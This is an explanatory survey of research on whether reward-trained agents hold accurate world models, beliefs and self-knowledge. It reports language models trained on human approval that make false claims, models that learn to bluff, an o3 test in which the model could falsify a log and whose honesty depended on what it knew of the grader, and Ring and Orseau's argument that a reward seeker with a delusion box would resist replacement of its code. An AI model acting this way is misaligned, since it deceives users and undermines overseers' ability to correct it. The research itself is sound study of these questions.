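Suppose that leaving the dock can take the robot to the kitchen, the hall or the bathroom. Under its first goal, these rooms are worth 10, 5 and 0, and the robot values leaving the dock at 7. The probabilities of reaching the three rooms could be 0.7, 0 and 0.3, or 0.4, 0.6 and 0, among many others. Under a second goal, the hall is worth 10 and the other rooms are worth 0, and the robot values leaving at 2. The hall must then have a probability of 0.2. For leaving to be worth 7 under the first goal, the kitchen must have a probability of 0.6, which leaves 0.2 for the bathroom.

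In general, if an action has at most $N$ possible results and the tester knows what they are, almost any $N - 1$ reward functions are enough. If actions have fixed results and the world is finite, almost any single reward function is enough, because different states nearly always have different values. One familiar exception is a maze with reward only at the exit, where two places equally far from the exit have the same value.

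Letcher and colleagues tried to recover world models from agents that had learned values without an explicit model, which the earlier experiment had not tested. One agent controlled Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints, and trained on only four target positions for the arm's fingertip. Its value estimates were inaccurate, with a normalised squared error of 0.57, but the model recovered from them had an error of only 0.00012. The researchers then trained new policies entirely inside that model. These policies did almost as well as possible on three unfamiliar goals, including one that required a particular speed, although the original agent had trained only on positions.

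A model can be this much better than the values it came from because P-learning uses the relations between values. An agent can overestimate all its prospects and still have the differences roughly right. The method may also add some of the accuracy, since it trains a new model and is given the reward function. In MountainCar, a game about driving up a hill, one agent trained on positions and another on speeds. Their recovered models were about 42 times closer to each other than to the truth. Letcher and colleagues take this as a sign that agents with very different goals can encode similar models. But the two models also share an error, which the extraction method may have caused.

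They suggest that training on a few goals tends to produce an accurate model of everything those goals depend on. That would include the speed of a robot's arm, which determines where the arm will be next, but not necessarily a television that never affects the robot's work. Across networks of different sizes, agents that earned more reward also had more accurate models (rank correlation 0.98), though bigger networks may have improved both.

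### What a value function picks up

*Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (Naderi, Akherati and Chen, 2026) studies a single agent with a single reward scheme in a richer world called Crafter, a simplified version of the game Minecraft with 22 achievements. The agent earns a reward of 1 the first time it reaches each achievement, and gains or loses 0.1 when its health changes. Naderi and colleagues altered one feature of a scene at a time and recorded how the agent's estimate of its future reward changed.

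A diamond is useless without an iron pickaxe, and in 95.6% of the scenes tested, the agent's reward estimate was highest when both were present. If the agent had learned only that diamonds go with reward, adding a diamond would always have raised the estimate. The agent also rated ripe plants above unripe ones, which it cannot eat, in 99.3% of cases. In about 82% of cases, nearby water raised the estimate more when the agent was thirsty and in poor health than in the other conditions the researchers compared.

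The agent also used its inventory as a shortcut for estimating how many rewards were left to collect. It has no memory, so it must make this estimate from the current scene, and a fuller inventory usually means that it has already earned more achievements. When the researchers swapped the inventories of early and late scenes, the late inventory lowered the estimate in both scenes for 89.1% of pairs. The shortcut is reasonable during normal play, but it gives the wrong estimate when someone hands the agent extra tools.

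Naderi and colleagues describe all this as an implicit world model. Their tests support a narrower claim, because the value function predicts reward and not the next scene. It has learned when a diamond or a drink earns reward. The agent's behaviour late in the game shows how closely its knowledge follows the reward. In 69% of evaluation episodes, it ended its life in lava. This reflected a good estimate of reward rather than a mistake about the world, since dying in lava carried no penalty, whereas slowly losing health would have reduced its reward. The behaviour stopped when the researchers added a penalty of 2 for dying.

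### What memory must hold

An agent without a memory can only guess at what it cannot see. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) ask what an agent must remember if it does not know which of several worlds it is in. Suppose a robot works in two flats with identical halls, and its task requires the left door in one flat and the right door in the other. To do well in both, the robot must arrive in the hall with a different memory in each flat, because it cannot tell from the hall which door to take.

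Yamin and colleagues measure how different the memories must be. Let $\rho$ be the lowest probability with which a nearly perfect agent reaches the hall, $\varepsilon_{\text{gap}}$ the cost of choosing the wrong door there, and $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$ the most reward the agent loses compared with a perfect one. The distance between the two distributions of memory states, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap, is at least

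$$1 - \eta_1 - \eta_2, \qquad \eta_i = \frac{\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}}{\rho\,\gamma^{t_i}\,\varepsilon_{\text{gap}}}$$

where $t_i$ is the time at which the agent reaches the hall in flat $i$. If the robot always reaches the hall, the wrong door costs 10, the robot loses at most 1, and discounting is negligible, then each $\eta$ is 0.1 and the distance is at least 0.8. Someone who could read the robot's memory would be able to tell which flat it was in about 90% of the time.

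The requirement covers only differences that call for different actions. If the flats differ only in the colour of a wall, and that colour never affects the robot's choices, its memory need not differ between them. Yamin and colleagues also prove that a tester can decode the world's local probabilities from an agent's memory, but only if that memory is good enough to predict the value of many additional goals, each a test of what one action will do. The robot can succeed in both flats without such a memory.

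An agent may also need to know what causes what in order to cope with changes to the world. Richens and Tom Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent able to adapt to a wide enough range of changes must have learned a causal model. Suppose the hall light and the heating in a flat always come on together. A robot can pursue any number of goals there without knowing whether one turns on the other, but it will need to know once an electrician disconnects one of them. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

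### How far the theorems reach

The theorems about general agents apply to a reward maximiser only if its reward depends on many different goals. A household robot rewarded for doing whatever its owner asks roughly meets this condition, and it must know what its actions do to earn close to the maximum reward. The condition is not met by a robot rewarded only when its dirt sensor detects no dirt, however intelligently it pursues that reward.

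The theorems show that an agent with certain abilities must carry certain information, but not that training on reward will produce those abilities. An agent that never learns an accurate model may simply be less general. Richens and colleagues similarly conclude that building an agent that can handle long, varied tasks in the real world is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of that world.

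The theorems don't apply to an agent that can control its own observations, as with the delusion box, if its goals concern only what it observes. Cifuentes removes the assumption of full observation, but the goals are still about the world, so that result doesn't cover such an agent either. The theorems therefore do not contradict Ring and Orseau's argument. For example, an agent that has to make a kitchen clean needs accurate probabilities for what its actions will do there, while an agent that has to make the kitchen look clean may need to understand only its camera.

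Even where the theorems apply, they show only that a policy *contains* information. Suppose an engineer who knows the flat well writes out the best action for every goal and situation, and stores the list in a robot. The robot would pass every test in Theorem 1, and a tester could recover the odds of reaching the kitchen from its choices. Yet the robot only looks up answers. The engineer did all the predicting, and the tester turns the answers back into probabilities. Richens and colleagues don't claim that an agent uses the extracted model for planning or anything else, and they make no claim about what it knows in a deeper sense.

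Their method can also recover a false model. If an agent acts almost perfectly given its beliefs, but those beliefs are wrong, the same questions reveal the wrong beliefs just as precisely. The robot's switch to beeping at $k = 5$ shows that it expects to reach the kitchen one time in ten, but only its failures at the actual task would show that this expectation is wrong.

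## Does reward distort what an agent believes, or only what it says?

An agent with no incentive to learn about the television may never model it. It would be worse if reward could turn an accurate belief into a false one. Suppose the kitchen floor is filthy, and the cleaning robot's owner asks about the kitchen and rewards good news. The robot could come to believe that the floor is clean, which is a *false belief*. It could know the floor is filthy but report that it is clean, which is a *false statement*. Or it could correctly report a filthy floor and then return to its dock without cleaning, which is a *failure to act on belief*. The floor stays dirty in all three cases, so the owner would have to look inside the robot, or at least question it, to find out what went wrong.

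### Wishful thinking as a learning fault

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, explains in *Reward Is Not Enough* how learning from reward could produce false beliefs. He imagines a man, Ned, whose whole brain learns by one rule. When something very bad happens, the rule adjusts connections throughout Ned's brain to make that event less likely in similar situations. Ned goes camping in the outback, wakes to a scuttling sound, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider running towards him. The rule makes camping less appealing, as it should. But it also makes him less likely to open his eyes when he hears scuttling, and his visual system less likely to classify a moving black shape as a spider.

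The rule goes wrong because recognising the spider is one of the causes of the fright. Suppose Ned meets a spider on a fraction $c$ of his nights and recognises it with probability $q$. If each recognised spider causes him one unit of fright, his average fright per night is $c \times q$. He could halve this by camping half as often or by recognising half as many of the spiders he meets, and the rule does not favour the first change over the second.

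If bites from a spider that Ned fails to recognise reduced his reward by 3 units on average, he would lose more by missing spiders than by seeing them, and the same rule would make him better at recognising them. Wishful thinking is therefore most likely where bad news hurts at once and the harm from ignoring it comes late, rarely or never.

Ring and Orseau's agents choose the delusion box knowingly, but Ned never decides to stop recognising spiders and would not notice that he had stopped.

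### Training beliefs and actions separately

Byrnes takes the remedy from AI theorist Abram Demski. In Byrnes's account, Demski describes the *actor-critic* learner, a common design in reinforcement learning, as having two parts. The actor chooses actions and is trained by reward. The critic predicts how much reward will follow, and it learns only from how accurate its predictions are. A critic trained to maximise reward could just predict high reward whatever happened. If Ned were built this way, the fright would change his holiday plans, while his visual system would learn from whether black shapes turned out to be spiders.

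Even with this separation, reward can still affect what Ned sees, because opening his eyes is an action and reward can teach him to keep them shut. His visual system would still be right about whatever reached it, but it would receive less information, as with the robot parked on its glossy tile.

Byrnes argues that brains have such a separation:

- Early sensory processing seems to learn purely by predicting its inputs.
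- Some higher visual areas seem to have a reward of their own for noticing important things, whether good or bad.
- The brainstem and hypothalamus, which calculate reward signals, seem to do almost no learning. If they learned to maximise a signal that they calculate themselves, they could simply raise it.
- The amygdala and other areas that help to assess situations seem to have their own training signals.

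He also describes how birds learn to sing. The part of the brain that controls the song gets more reward when the song sounds better. Another part decides whether to practise or look for food. It gets more reward for practising when the song sounds worse, so a single reward signal could not serve both parts.

This is one researcher's reading of the neuroscience, and he hedges most of it. It also describes where training signals go, which is only indirect evidence of how accurate the resulting beliefs are. People do think wishfully, as denial in addiction suggests, so either the separation is incomplete or wishes influence beliefs in another way, such as by affecting what people choose to look at.

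In his reply to *Reward is enough*, Byrnes finds the paper's hypothesis trivially true if evolution counts as the process that maximises reward, since evolution did produce perception and language. He thinks brains are evidence against the hypothesis if it means that one reward signal trains everything within an animal's lifetime. He expects some to object that a system with several separately trained parts still counts as reinforcement learning. He would accept that, though he doesn't read the paper that way.

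Language models learn to predict text before they are trained on reward, but both stages usually adjust the same network. Nothing in reward training protects what the model learned from predicting text, so only experiments can show whether reward leaves it intact.

### Claims that come loose from beliefs

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tested what happens when the reward comes from people's approval. The title comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit as speech produced with indifference to truth. In the main experiment, a language model worked as a shopping assistant for a customer who wanted a product with a certain feature. In 1,200 scenarios the assistant had private information that the cheapest product had the feature, in another 1,200 it had private information that the product lacked it, and in another 1,200 it had no information either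 way.

To measure belief, the researchers put a multiple-choice question to the model and recorded the probability it gave to each answer. To measure the claim, they had another language model classify what the assistant told the customer. They then calculated a "Bullshit Index":

$$\text{BI} = 1 - |r(p, y)|$$

Here $p$ is the probability the model gives a statement, $y$ is 1 if the model asserts the statement and 0 if it denies it, and $r$ is the correlation between them. Suppose a model gives four statements probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. If it asserts the first two and denies the others, the index is about 0.01. If it asserts the first three and denies the last, the index is about 0.35. If it asserts only the first and the last, the index is 1, because its claims are uncorrelated with its beliefs. A model that always asserts what it disbelieves also scores close to 0, so the index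 measures indifference rather than dishonesty.

The table gives the percentage of cases in which the assistant claimed the product had the feature, before and after training on human approval.

| Assistant's information | Llama-2-7b, before | Llama-2-7b, after | Llama-3-8b, before | Llama-3-8b, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 76.5 | 94.5 | 87.5 | 97.8 |
| Nothing either way | 22.3 | 79.1 | 20.9 | 84.5 |
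| Product lacks the feature | 18.8 | 70.9 | 11.8 | 67.9 |

After the training, more than 80% of replies earned the top satisfaction rating, and the index rose by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that the models were no longer committed to reporting the truth, but had not become confused about it.

The index alone can't establish that, because it would also rise if training had scrambled the models' beliefs without changing their claims. The better evidence is that after training the models made many more positive claims even where the multiple-choice test showed a low probability that they were true. The study therefore mainly shows models making false statements rather than holding false beliefs. But the models date from 2023 and 2024 and are very small by current standards, and the multiple-choice test also measures what a model says, though in a setting with no customer to please.

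### Bluffing

More recent work looks for belief in a model's internal activity. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, gave small models logic puzzles, each with facts, rules and a goal. The model had to say whether the goal followed from the facts. It earned a reward of $b$ for claiming, without proof, that the goal followed, and $r$ for correctly demonstrating that it did not. The researchers designed this to resemble software testing, in which a test can prove that a program has a bug but not that it has none. When the goal didn't follow, the model could always earn $b$ by bluffing that it did.

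If a successful demonstration earns $r$ and a model's demonstrations succeed with probability $p$, an honest attempt earns $pr$ on average. Training favours bluffing when the reward for a bluff, $b$, is larger than this. One of the models started with $p = 0.77$, so bluffing would earn more if $r$ and $b$ were both 1, but honesty would earn more if $b$ were reduced to 0.5. The researchers tested this rule in seven conditions, including tasks with computer programs and school mathematics, and no run in which $pr$ exceeded $b$ ended in bluffing. Setting the reward for the honest verdict too high also caused errors, and when $pr$ was three times $b$, two programming models called about half of all correct programs buggy.

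Before this training, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a *probe*, a simple formula that predicts from a model's internal activity whether a puzzle's goal follows. They then applied the same probe to ten models that had learned to bluff. When comparing a random puzzle whose goal follows with a random one whose goal doesn't, the probe still gave the first a higher score 92% to 99% of the time. But the scores of puzzles whose goals don't follow had risen, so with its original cutoff the probe now misclassified 55% to 98% of them as having goals that follow, in line with the models' answers.

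For example, with a cutoff of 0.5, the two kinds of puzzle might have scored 0.8 and 0.2 before training, and 0.9 and 0.7 afterwards. The models still distinguished the two kinds, as they would need to do to answer correctly, which is why the researchers call the behaviour bluffing. This supports the view that training distorted what the models say rather than what they believe, but less clearly than the word "bluffing" suggests. Someone who thinks the original cutoff marks what a model believes would say that the models' beliefs had changed along with their answers. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) also warns that probes of this kind may track how coherent or likely a statement is, rather than whether the model believes it.

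Training can also remove most of the internal sign that a statement is false. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), an internal readout of falsity was 0.006 for a false fact the model had been trained on, but 0.324 for false facts taught only to other models. Models with low readings also defended falsehoods more stubbornly. They still held to a false fact after a user's objections in 47% to 55% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) found more variation. All its models learned to assert false facts, but in some the true fact still strongly outweighed the false one internally, and those models tended to be more misaligned. The models in *Knowingly Wrong*, at least, learned from false text, not from a reward for convenient answers. The two studies show that a model trained to say something false may or may not come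 to represent it as true, but they don't establish which outcome reward tends to produce.

The experiment on OpenAI's o3 gives a further hint that reward distorts what a model says rather than what it believes. Højmark and colleagues repeated their honesty test with a task in which the model could falsify a log. Again, the late version's honesty depended far more than the early version's on what it had learned about the grader. Both late copies had gone through the same reinforcement learning, so that training can't have erased the facts that the more honest copy reported.

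### Agents that answer too soon

A model can also state its belief correctly and then ignore it. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that must gather evidence before answering. In one task, an object is under one of four cups. The agent has lifted cups 1 and 3 without finding it, and writes that cups 2 and 4 are still possible. It should lift another cup, but it often guesses instead.

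The researchers used three vision-language models, which handle both images and text, and three sets of tasks:

- *HiddenGames* has seven kinds of game, including Minesweeper and searches for hidden objects. The agents trained on these kinds of game and took the test on new examples.
- *Pro-Worlds* has 15 visual puzzles in which the agent sees a large scene through a small movable window. It has up to 35 moves before it must choose an answer.
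- *RoboQuest* has ten tasks in simulated kitchens, such as finding the odd parcel by weighing.

Before each action, the agent listed the answers it still considered possible. On turns when the evidence was insufficient and the agent had listed several answers, the untrained models answered anyway between 3% and 68% of the time, depending on the model and the tasks.

Rewarding the final answer did not solve the problem. With two cups left, a guess is right half the time, and a lucky guess earns as much as a well-supported answer. A true reward maximiser would still lift another cup, because it could then answer correctly with only a small penalty for the delay. But the training method learned by comparing whole attempts, and by the end of training 19% to 53% of the groups it compared contained no successful attempt, so it could learn nothing from them. The models therefore failed to learn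 the behaviour that earns the most reward, and they were already answering too soon before the experiment's training began.

Sin and colleagues instead rewarded each action according to the evidence. The simulator contains the rules of each training game, so it can compute the exact probability of every answer after each observation. It then scores the agent's action by comparing it with that of a teacher that plans with these probabilities. With two cups left, lifting one of them scores 0 and naming cup 4 scores −7.42, even if the object is there.

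This raised accuracy by an average of 17.1 percentage points over the untrained models. Rewarding only the final answer, with the same kind of learning method, lowered accuracy by 1 point. The trained agents also improved on Pro-Worlds and RoboQuest, which they had not seen in training. When the evidence was insufficient and their line named several answers, they answered only 0.1% to 2.2% of the time.

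Training adjusts both the agent's action and the line that states its belief, but the reward does not depend on that line. The researchers also tried rewarding the line for matching the evidence. The table shows one model's accuracy in per cent. The three trained versions used the same amount of training data.

| What the reward scored | HiddenGames | Pro-Worlds | RoboQuest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (untrained) | 24.5 | 18.2 | 34.0 |
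| Actions | 35.3 | 23.9 | 55.5 |
| Actions and stated beliefs | 35.9 | 21.7 | 45.8 |
| Stated beliefs only | 24.6 | 14.6 | 19.7 |

Rewarding the agent for stating the right belief did not teach it to use that belief. Across all turns, the successful training made the agent's stated beliefs match the evidence more often in some settings and less often in others. On the tasks with objects on a table, when the agent's final stated belief named a single answer, that answer was right only 57% of the time. The gain from this training came from waiting for more evidence before answering. On HiddenGames, answering with more evidence added 26.7 points, while worse answers at the same level of evidence took away 8.5.

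The study therefore shows that agents can fail to act on their beliefs, and that a reward can largely correct this while leaving many false beliefs in place. However, a trained agent was less likely to answer when its line wrongly named a single answer than when it rightly did so. One model on HiddenGames answered 32% of the time in the first case and 66% in the second. Its actions evidently drew on information that its line left out, so the line is only a partial record of what the agent believes.

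### Calibration

Researchers can also use confidence to compare a model's statements with its knowledge. A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 70% of the questions it answers with 70% confidence. To measure calibration error, researchers usually group answers by confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. A model that is 90% confident of every answer and right on 60% of them has a calibration error of 0.3.

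In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on mathematics problems, rewarding only correct answers. They measured its confidence both by the probability it gave to the words of its response and by the number it stated when asked. The figures are averages over five mathematics tests. "Discrimination" is the chance that the model is more confident in a correct answer than in a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

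| Measure of confidence | Stage | Accuracy | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response probability | Before | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.796 |
| Response probability | After | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.749 |
| Stated number | Before | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.609 |
| Stated number | After | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.532 |

Calibration error fell on both measures, mostly because the model got more answers right, but its confidence became a less reliable guide to which answers were right. On one competition test, its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to more than 0.98 during training. Overconfidence, which Ma and colleagues measure separately, rose from 0.312 to 0.362 for response probability but fell from 0.426 to 0.363 for stated numbers. The exact values are hard to interpret because, by the formula they give, overconfidence can never exceed calibration error, yet it does for response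 probability.

A high probability of giving an answer is a fact about the model's policy, and a rational agent can be certain what it will answer without being certain that the answer is right. Suppose a model has good reason to think that answer A has a 60% chance of being right and answer B 40%. If it answers A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, it will be right 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. If it always answers A, it will be right 60% of the time. Reward for correctness therefore pushes the probability of saying A towards 100%, although A is no more likely to be true. The confidence the model states is closer to a report of belief, but a reward for correct answers gives it no incentive to state that confidence accurately. These results are therefore better evidence that the model makes false statements about its confidence than that it has false beliefs about mathematics.

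The obvious repair is to reward accurate confidence as well. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes a method that does this, because a reward for correctness alone encourages models to guess when uncertain. The method subtracts a penalty equal to the squared gap between the stated confidence $q$ and the result, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer is right with probability $p$, the expected penalty is

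$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2,$$

which is smallest when $q = p$. For $p = 0.6$, stating 60% costs 0.24 on average and stating 100% costs 0.40.

The penalty can't be the whole reward, though, because a model could avoid it by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) works out conditions under which a reward encourages both correct answers and accurate confidence. It also describes rewards that favour too much or too little confidence, and in its experiments models tended to develop the bias that their reward favoured. Reward thus shapes the confidence a model states, as it shaped what the shopping assistant stated about products.

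Combining accuracy and calibration in one reward can reduce accuracy. In Ma and colleagues' tests, the method with the squared penalty cut the calibration error to 0.139 but was only 56.5% accurate. They argue that when a model is overconfident, the changes that would improve its accuracy partly conflict with those that would improve its calibration. Their own method has the model write its answer first and its confidence second, then trains the answer only for correctness and the confidence only for calibration. This method was 60.8% accurate, with a calibration error of 0.128. When they removed the separation, accuracy fell to 57.3% and the error rose to 0.258.

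This is a partial version of the remedy that Byrnes and Demski describe. Each signal trains a different part of the output, but both still adjust the same network. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) comes closer because it trains confidence without reward. It reads a confidence estimate directly from the model and corrects that estimate according to its error, as with any predictor. Accuracy and calibration both improved in mathematics and programming, so the conflict between them may come from how researchers train confidence rather than from the aims themselves.

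Even a perfectly calibrated model can mislead people. DeVilling (2025) argues in *The Polite Liar*, a philosophical paper without experiments, that human raters prefer fluent, confident answers, so training on their approval teaches models to sound certain. He imagines a model that is 70% confident of its answers to 50 trivia questions and gets exactly 35 right. Its calibration is perfect, but it phrases every reply as "The answer is X", so a user who trusts the wording will accept 15 false answers.

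## Can a reward maximiser understand itself?

A calibrated model can estimate how often it is right, which is a limited form of self-knowledge. Fuller self-knowledge would include what the agent runs on, what could damage or alter it, and what it will do next. AIXI has the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, yet it has almost no knowledge of this kind.

### The player outside the game

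*Embedded Agency* compares AIXI to a man called Alexei playing a video game. Alexei sees the screen, presses the buttons, and can hold every possible game in his head. He never has to think about himself, because nothing in the game can reach him.

Two features of AIXI's definition put it in Alexei's position. First, AIXI considers only worlds that a computer program could describe. No program can compute AIXI, so those worlds don't include one with an exact copy of AIXI running inside it. Second, AIXI works out the value of each action by assuming that it will make the best choice at every later step. If nothing can interfere with the agent, that assumption is correct, and AIXI predicts its own choices without a model of itself. The assumption fails as soon as something in the world can change the computer that makes the choices.

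Suppose the cleaning robot runs on AIXI, receives a reward of 0.8 per second and plans 1,000 seconds ahead. A shortcut to the kitchen saves 10 seconds but passes a magnet that would scramble the robot's program and leave it driving in circles permanently. AIXI counts the shortcut as a gain of 8 because it assumes it will still choose well after passing the magnet, but the robot would actually lose almost 800.

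*Anvil Problem* gives the usual example, quoting the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that AIXI and a resource-limited version of it will "drop an anvil on their own heads just to see what happens", because they can't conceive of an outside event changing their own computations. This prediction is too confident, since AIXI experiments only when it expects the information to increase its reward. But if it did expect dropping the anvil to increase its reward, nothing it knows about its own computer would stop it.

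Orseau told Muehlhauser that the standard framework can handle part of this. The robot's camera and wheels belong to the environment, so AIXI can predict that a falling anvil would crush them and leave it unable to see, act or receive reward. His reply works as long as the "brain" is unbreakable, doesn't age, and is safe from drugs, heat and magnets. If any of these conditions fails, the agent may compute its actions differently from how it assumes it will. Orseau adds that software is even easier to tamper with than a human brain, and that an agent would generally find it hard to notice that someone had edited its memory.

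Hutter has suggested training AIXI to be careful. According to *The Problem with AIXI*, a trainer would watch its decisions and lower its reward a little as it began to lift the anvil. This could teach AIXI to avoid anvils and volcanoes, but the trainer would have to think of each kind of danger or hope that AIXI generalises from the ones it was trained on.

*Anvil Problem* also mentions an argument that a careful redefinition of AIXI might solve the problem in practice. The redefined agent keeps recalculating what it would have chosen, and can compare this with what its body did. If engineers harmlessly disturb its computer a few times, it sees its body depart from its choices and learns which physical events cause this. It can then infer that an anvil falling on the computer would permanently stop its body from following its choices. It still wouldn't believe that its choices depend on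 a computer, but it would protect the computer as if it did.

An agent with AIXI's design but a different aim, even that of learning the truth, would make the same assumption about its own future choices, so the pursuit of reward isn't the cause of this blind spot.

### Why a reward seeker would try to survive

In the second half of their 2011 paper, Ring and Orseau argue that once the environment can read and rewrite the agent's code, a reward seeker with a delusion box can behave like an agent that aims only to survive. An imaginary, infinitely fast computer outside the world still runs the code. The agent now outputs the code it proposes to run next, along with an ordinary action and a program for the box. The environment returns an observation and the code that will actually run next.

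This changes how the agent plans. Let $h'$ be the history after the next observation, and let $v(h', a')$ be the value of then taking action $a'$. The two kinds of agent value the future after $h'$ differently:

$$\text{AIXI's kind: } \max_{a'} v(h', a') \qquad\qquad \text{modifiable agent: } v(h', c(h'))$$

Here $c$ is the code the environment has returned, and $c(h')$ is the action that code would pick. The modifiable robot therefore calculates what its scrambled program would do after the robot passed the magnet, and takes the longer route.

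Ring and Orseau compare the modifiable reward seeker with a *survival agent*, whose utility is 1 at each step when its original code is intact and 0 otherwise. They analyse a simple case with two conditions. First, the only code that can replace the agent's own is a "simpleton", which always takes the same action and sets the delusion box to output 0. Second, the box can falsify the reward while leaving the agent's other information untouched, including information about the true reward. The argument then runs as follows:

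1. While its original code is running, the best possible reward seeker sets the box to give a reward of 1, the maximum.
2. If the environment replaces that code, the simpleton sets the box to 0, so the reward is 0.
3. The reward is therefore 1 exactly when the original code is running, which is also when the survival agent's utility is 1.
4. Both agents look equally far ahead, so they rank all courses of action in the same way and behave identically.

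Suppose a pipe has burst in the kitchen and the water will ruin the robot's program in 600 seconds. The robot plans 1,000 seconds ahead and has already set its box. It will collect a reward of 600 if it sits still and 1,000 if it spends 20 seconds closing the valve, since the box keeps giving reward while the robot works. The survival agent would calculate the same two totals.

The robot parked on its glossy tile never saw the flood, but this one has to know about it. It needs to know where its code is stored, what could overwrite it, who might want to, and which of its actions would stop them. Now that it has hijacked its reward, it has no reason to know whether the floor is clean, but it still has a strong reason to know about threats to itself. For the prediction-seeking agent, each observation of the real world might help it survive but might also cause a prediction error.

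The equivalence between the reward seeker and the survival agent holds when the agent already knows its environment. Ring and Orseau only expect that a learning agent would come to behave the same way. The equivalence also depends on the simpleton being the only alternative. If someone could install a faster version of the robot's program that also set the box to 1, the reward seeker would not object, but the survival agent would resist losing its original code.

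The wish to survive does not guarantee continued learning either. Ring and Orseau describe an environment that deletes the survival agent's program for one step whenever the agent takes a certain action. Once the agent is confident enough of this, it never takes that action again, so it will never find out if the danger later disappears.

### Putting the whole agent inside the world

The infinitely fast computer still keeps part of the agent outside the world. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, remove it and let the environment compute the agent. A designer chooses only the initial contents of a block of memory, $\pi_1$, with at most $\tilde l$ bits. After that, the world's own laws determine what happens:

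$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi_1 \in \Pi^{\tilde l}} V(\pi_1), \qquad V(\pi_{1:t-1}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{1:t-1})\,\big[\gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\big]$$

Here $\rho$ gives the probability of each next state of the memory, $u$ is the utility of the history so far, and $\gamma_t$ is the weight of step $t$. AIXI's formula maximises at every step, but this one maximises only once, at the start, because nobody outside the world makes later choices.

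Orseau and Ring illustrate the idea with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The agent starts as a square of cells, and its utility is 1 as long as a certain pattern, its "heart", survives. Moving patterns called gliders can drift in and destroy the heart. The best agent is the starting square that keeps it intact longest on average. In a dangerous world, that square may have to detect gliders and dodge them.

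An agent that calculates the effects of its own actions, including the effects of calculating, faces a puzzle of self-reference. Orseau and Ring avoid it by scoring every possible starting square and picking the best. The best square may or may not represent itself, depending on whether that helps it to score. For example, a square that survives because it happens to start behind a solid wall needs no self-knowledge.

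The framework defines success for an agent that is fully part of its world. *Embedded Agency* objects that the definition relies on a superintelligent designer who views the world from outside, when the problem was how to reason from within it. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful. In his interview with Muehlhauser, Orseau responds to such complaints by attributing the difficulty to the real world.

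### How self-knowledge can go wrong

In *Embedded Agency*, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant contrast Alexei with Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so she can't hold a complete model of it. It would also have to include every detail of Emmy, and that part alone would be as large as she is.

A model can alter what it describes. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone mapping an unfinished road whose builders will see the map and deliberately make it wrong by building the road differently. No map can then be accurate. An agent that predicts its own behaviour could face the same problem if it reacts to its predictions.

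Knowing too much about oneself can even interfere with simple choices. Suppose an agent can take either a \$5 note or a \$10 note, and compares the money it should expect given each choice. If it is certain it will take the \$10, it gives taking the \$5 a probability of zero. The expected value given that it takes the \$5 is then 0/0, which is undefined.

A second version of the agent reasons by logical proof. It takes the \$5 if it can prove the statement "if I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0". Otherwise it takes the \$10. It might seem that no such proof could exist, but consider what would happen if the agent found one:

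1. It would take the \$5 and receive 5, so the first half of the statement would be true.
2. It would not take the \$10. In logic, an "if" sentence with a false condition counts as true, so the second half would be true as well.
3. A proof of the statement would therefore make the statement true, and the agent can prove this much about itself.
4. Löb's theorem says that whenever a system can prove that a proof of some statement would make it true, it can prove the statement. With enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the \$5.

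The agent has perfect knowledge of its own code and no false beliefs, yet it loses \$5. It lacks a sensible way to reason about actions it isn't going to take. *Embedded Agency* suggests making agents try unlikely actions at random so they learn their consequences, but points out that a random act can have different results from a deliberate one. The paper surveys such problems and doesn't claim to solve them.

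An approximate self-model avoids some of the difficulty. Hibbard argues in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that an agent with limited memory and computing power can learn a rough model of itself, much as it learns a rough model of its environment, and use the self-model to judge damage and improvements. He sees no circularity in this because neither model is exact.

### Agents that predict their own actions

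Self-AIXI is a variant of AIXI that treats its own behaviour as something to learn about. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, give it two sets of hypotheses, one about its environment and one about its own policy. It updates both as it acts, then chooses

$$\pi_S(h) = \arg\max_a\, Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h, a)$$

where $\xi$ is its weighted mixture of environments, $\zeta$ is its weighted mixture of policies, and $Q$ is the future reward it expects from action $a$ if it then behaves as $\zeta$ predicts.

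Suppose the robot estimates a 70% chance that, once in the kitchen, it will clean properly and earn 10, and a 30% chance that it will wander about and earn 2. Self-AIXI values going to the kitchen at 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6. AIXI values it at 10 because it assumes it will do the best thing there. As Self-AIXI picks the better action each time, its record improves, and so does its forecast of itself. In small experiments, an approximation of Self-AIXI beat an approximation of AIXI in three environments and matched it in two.

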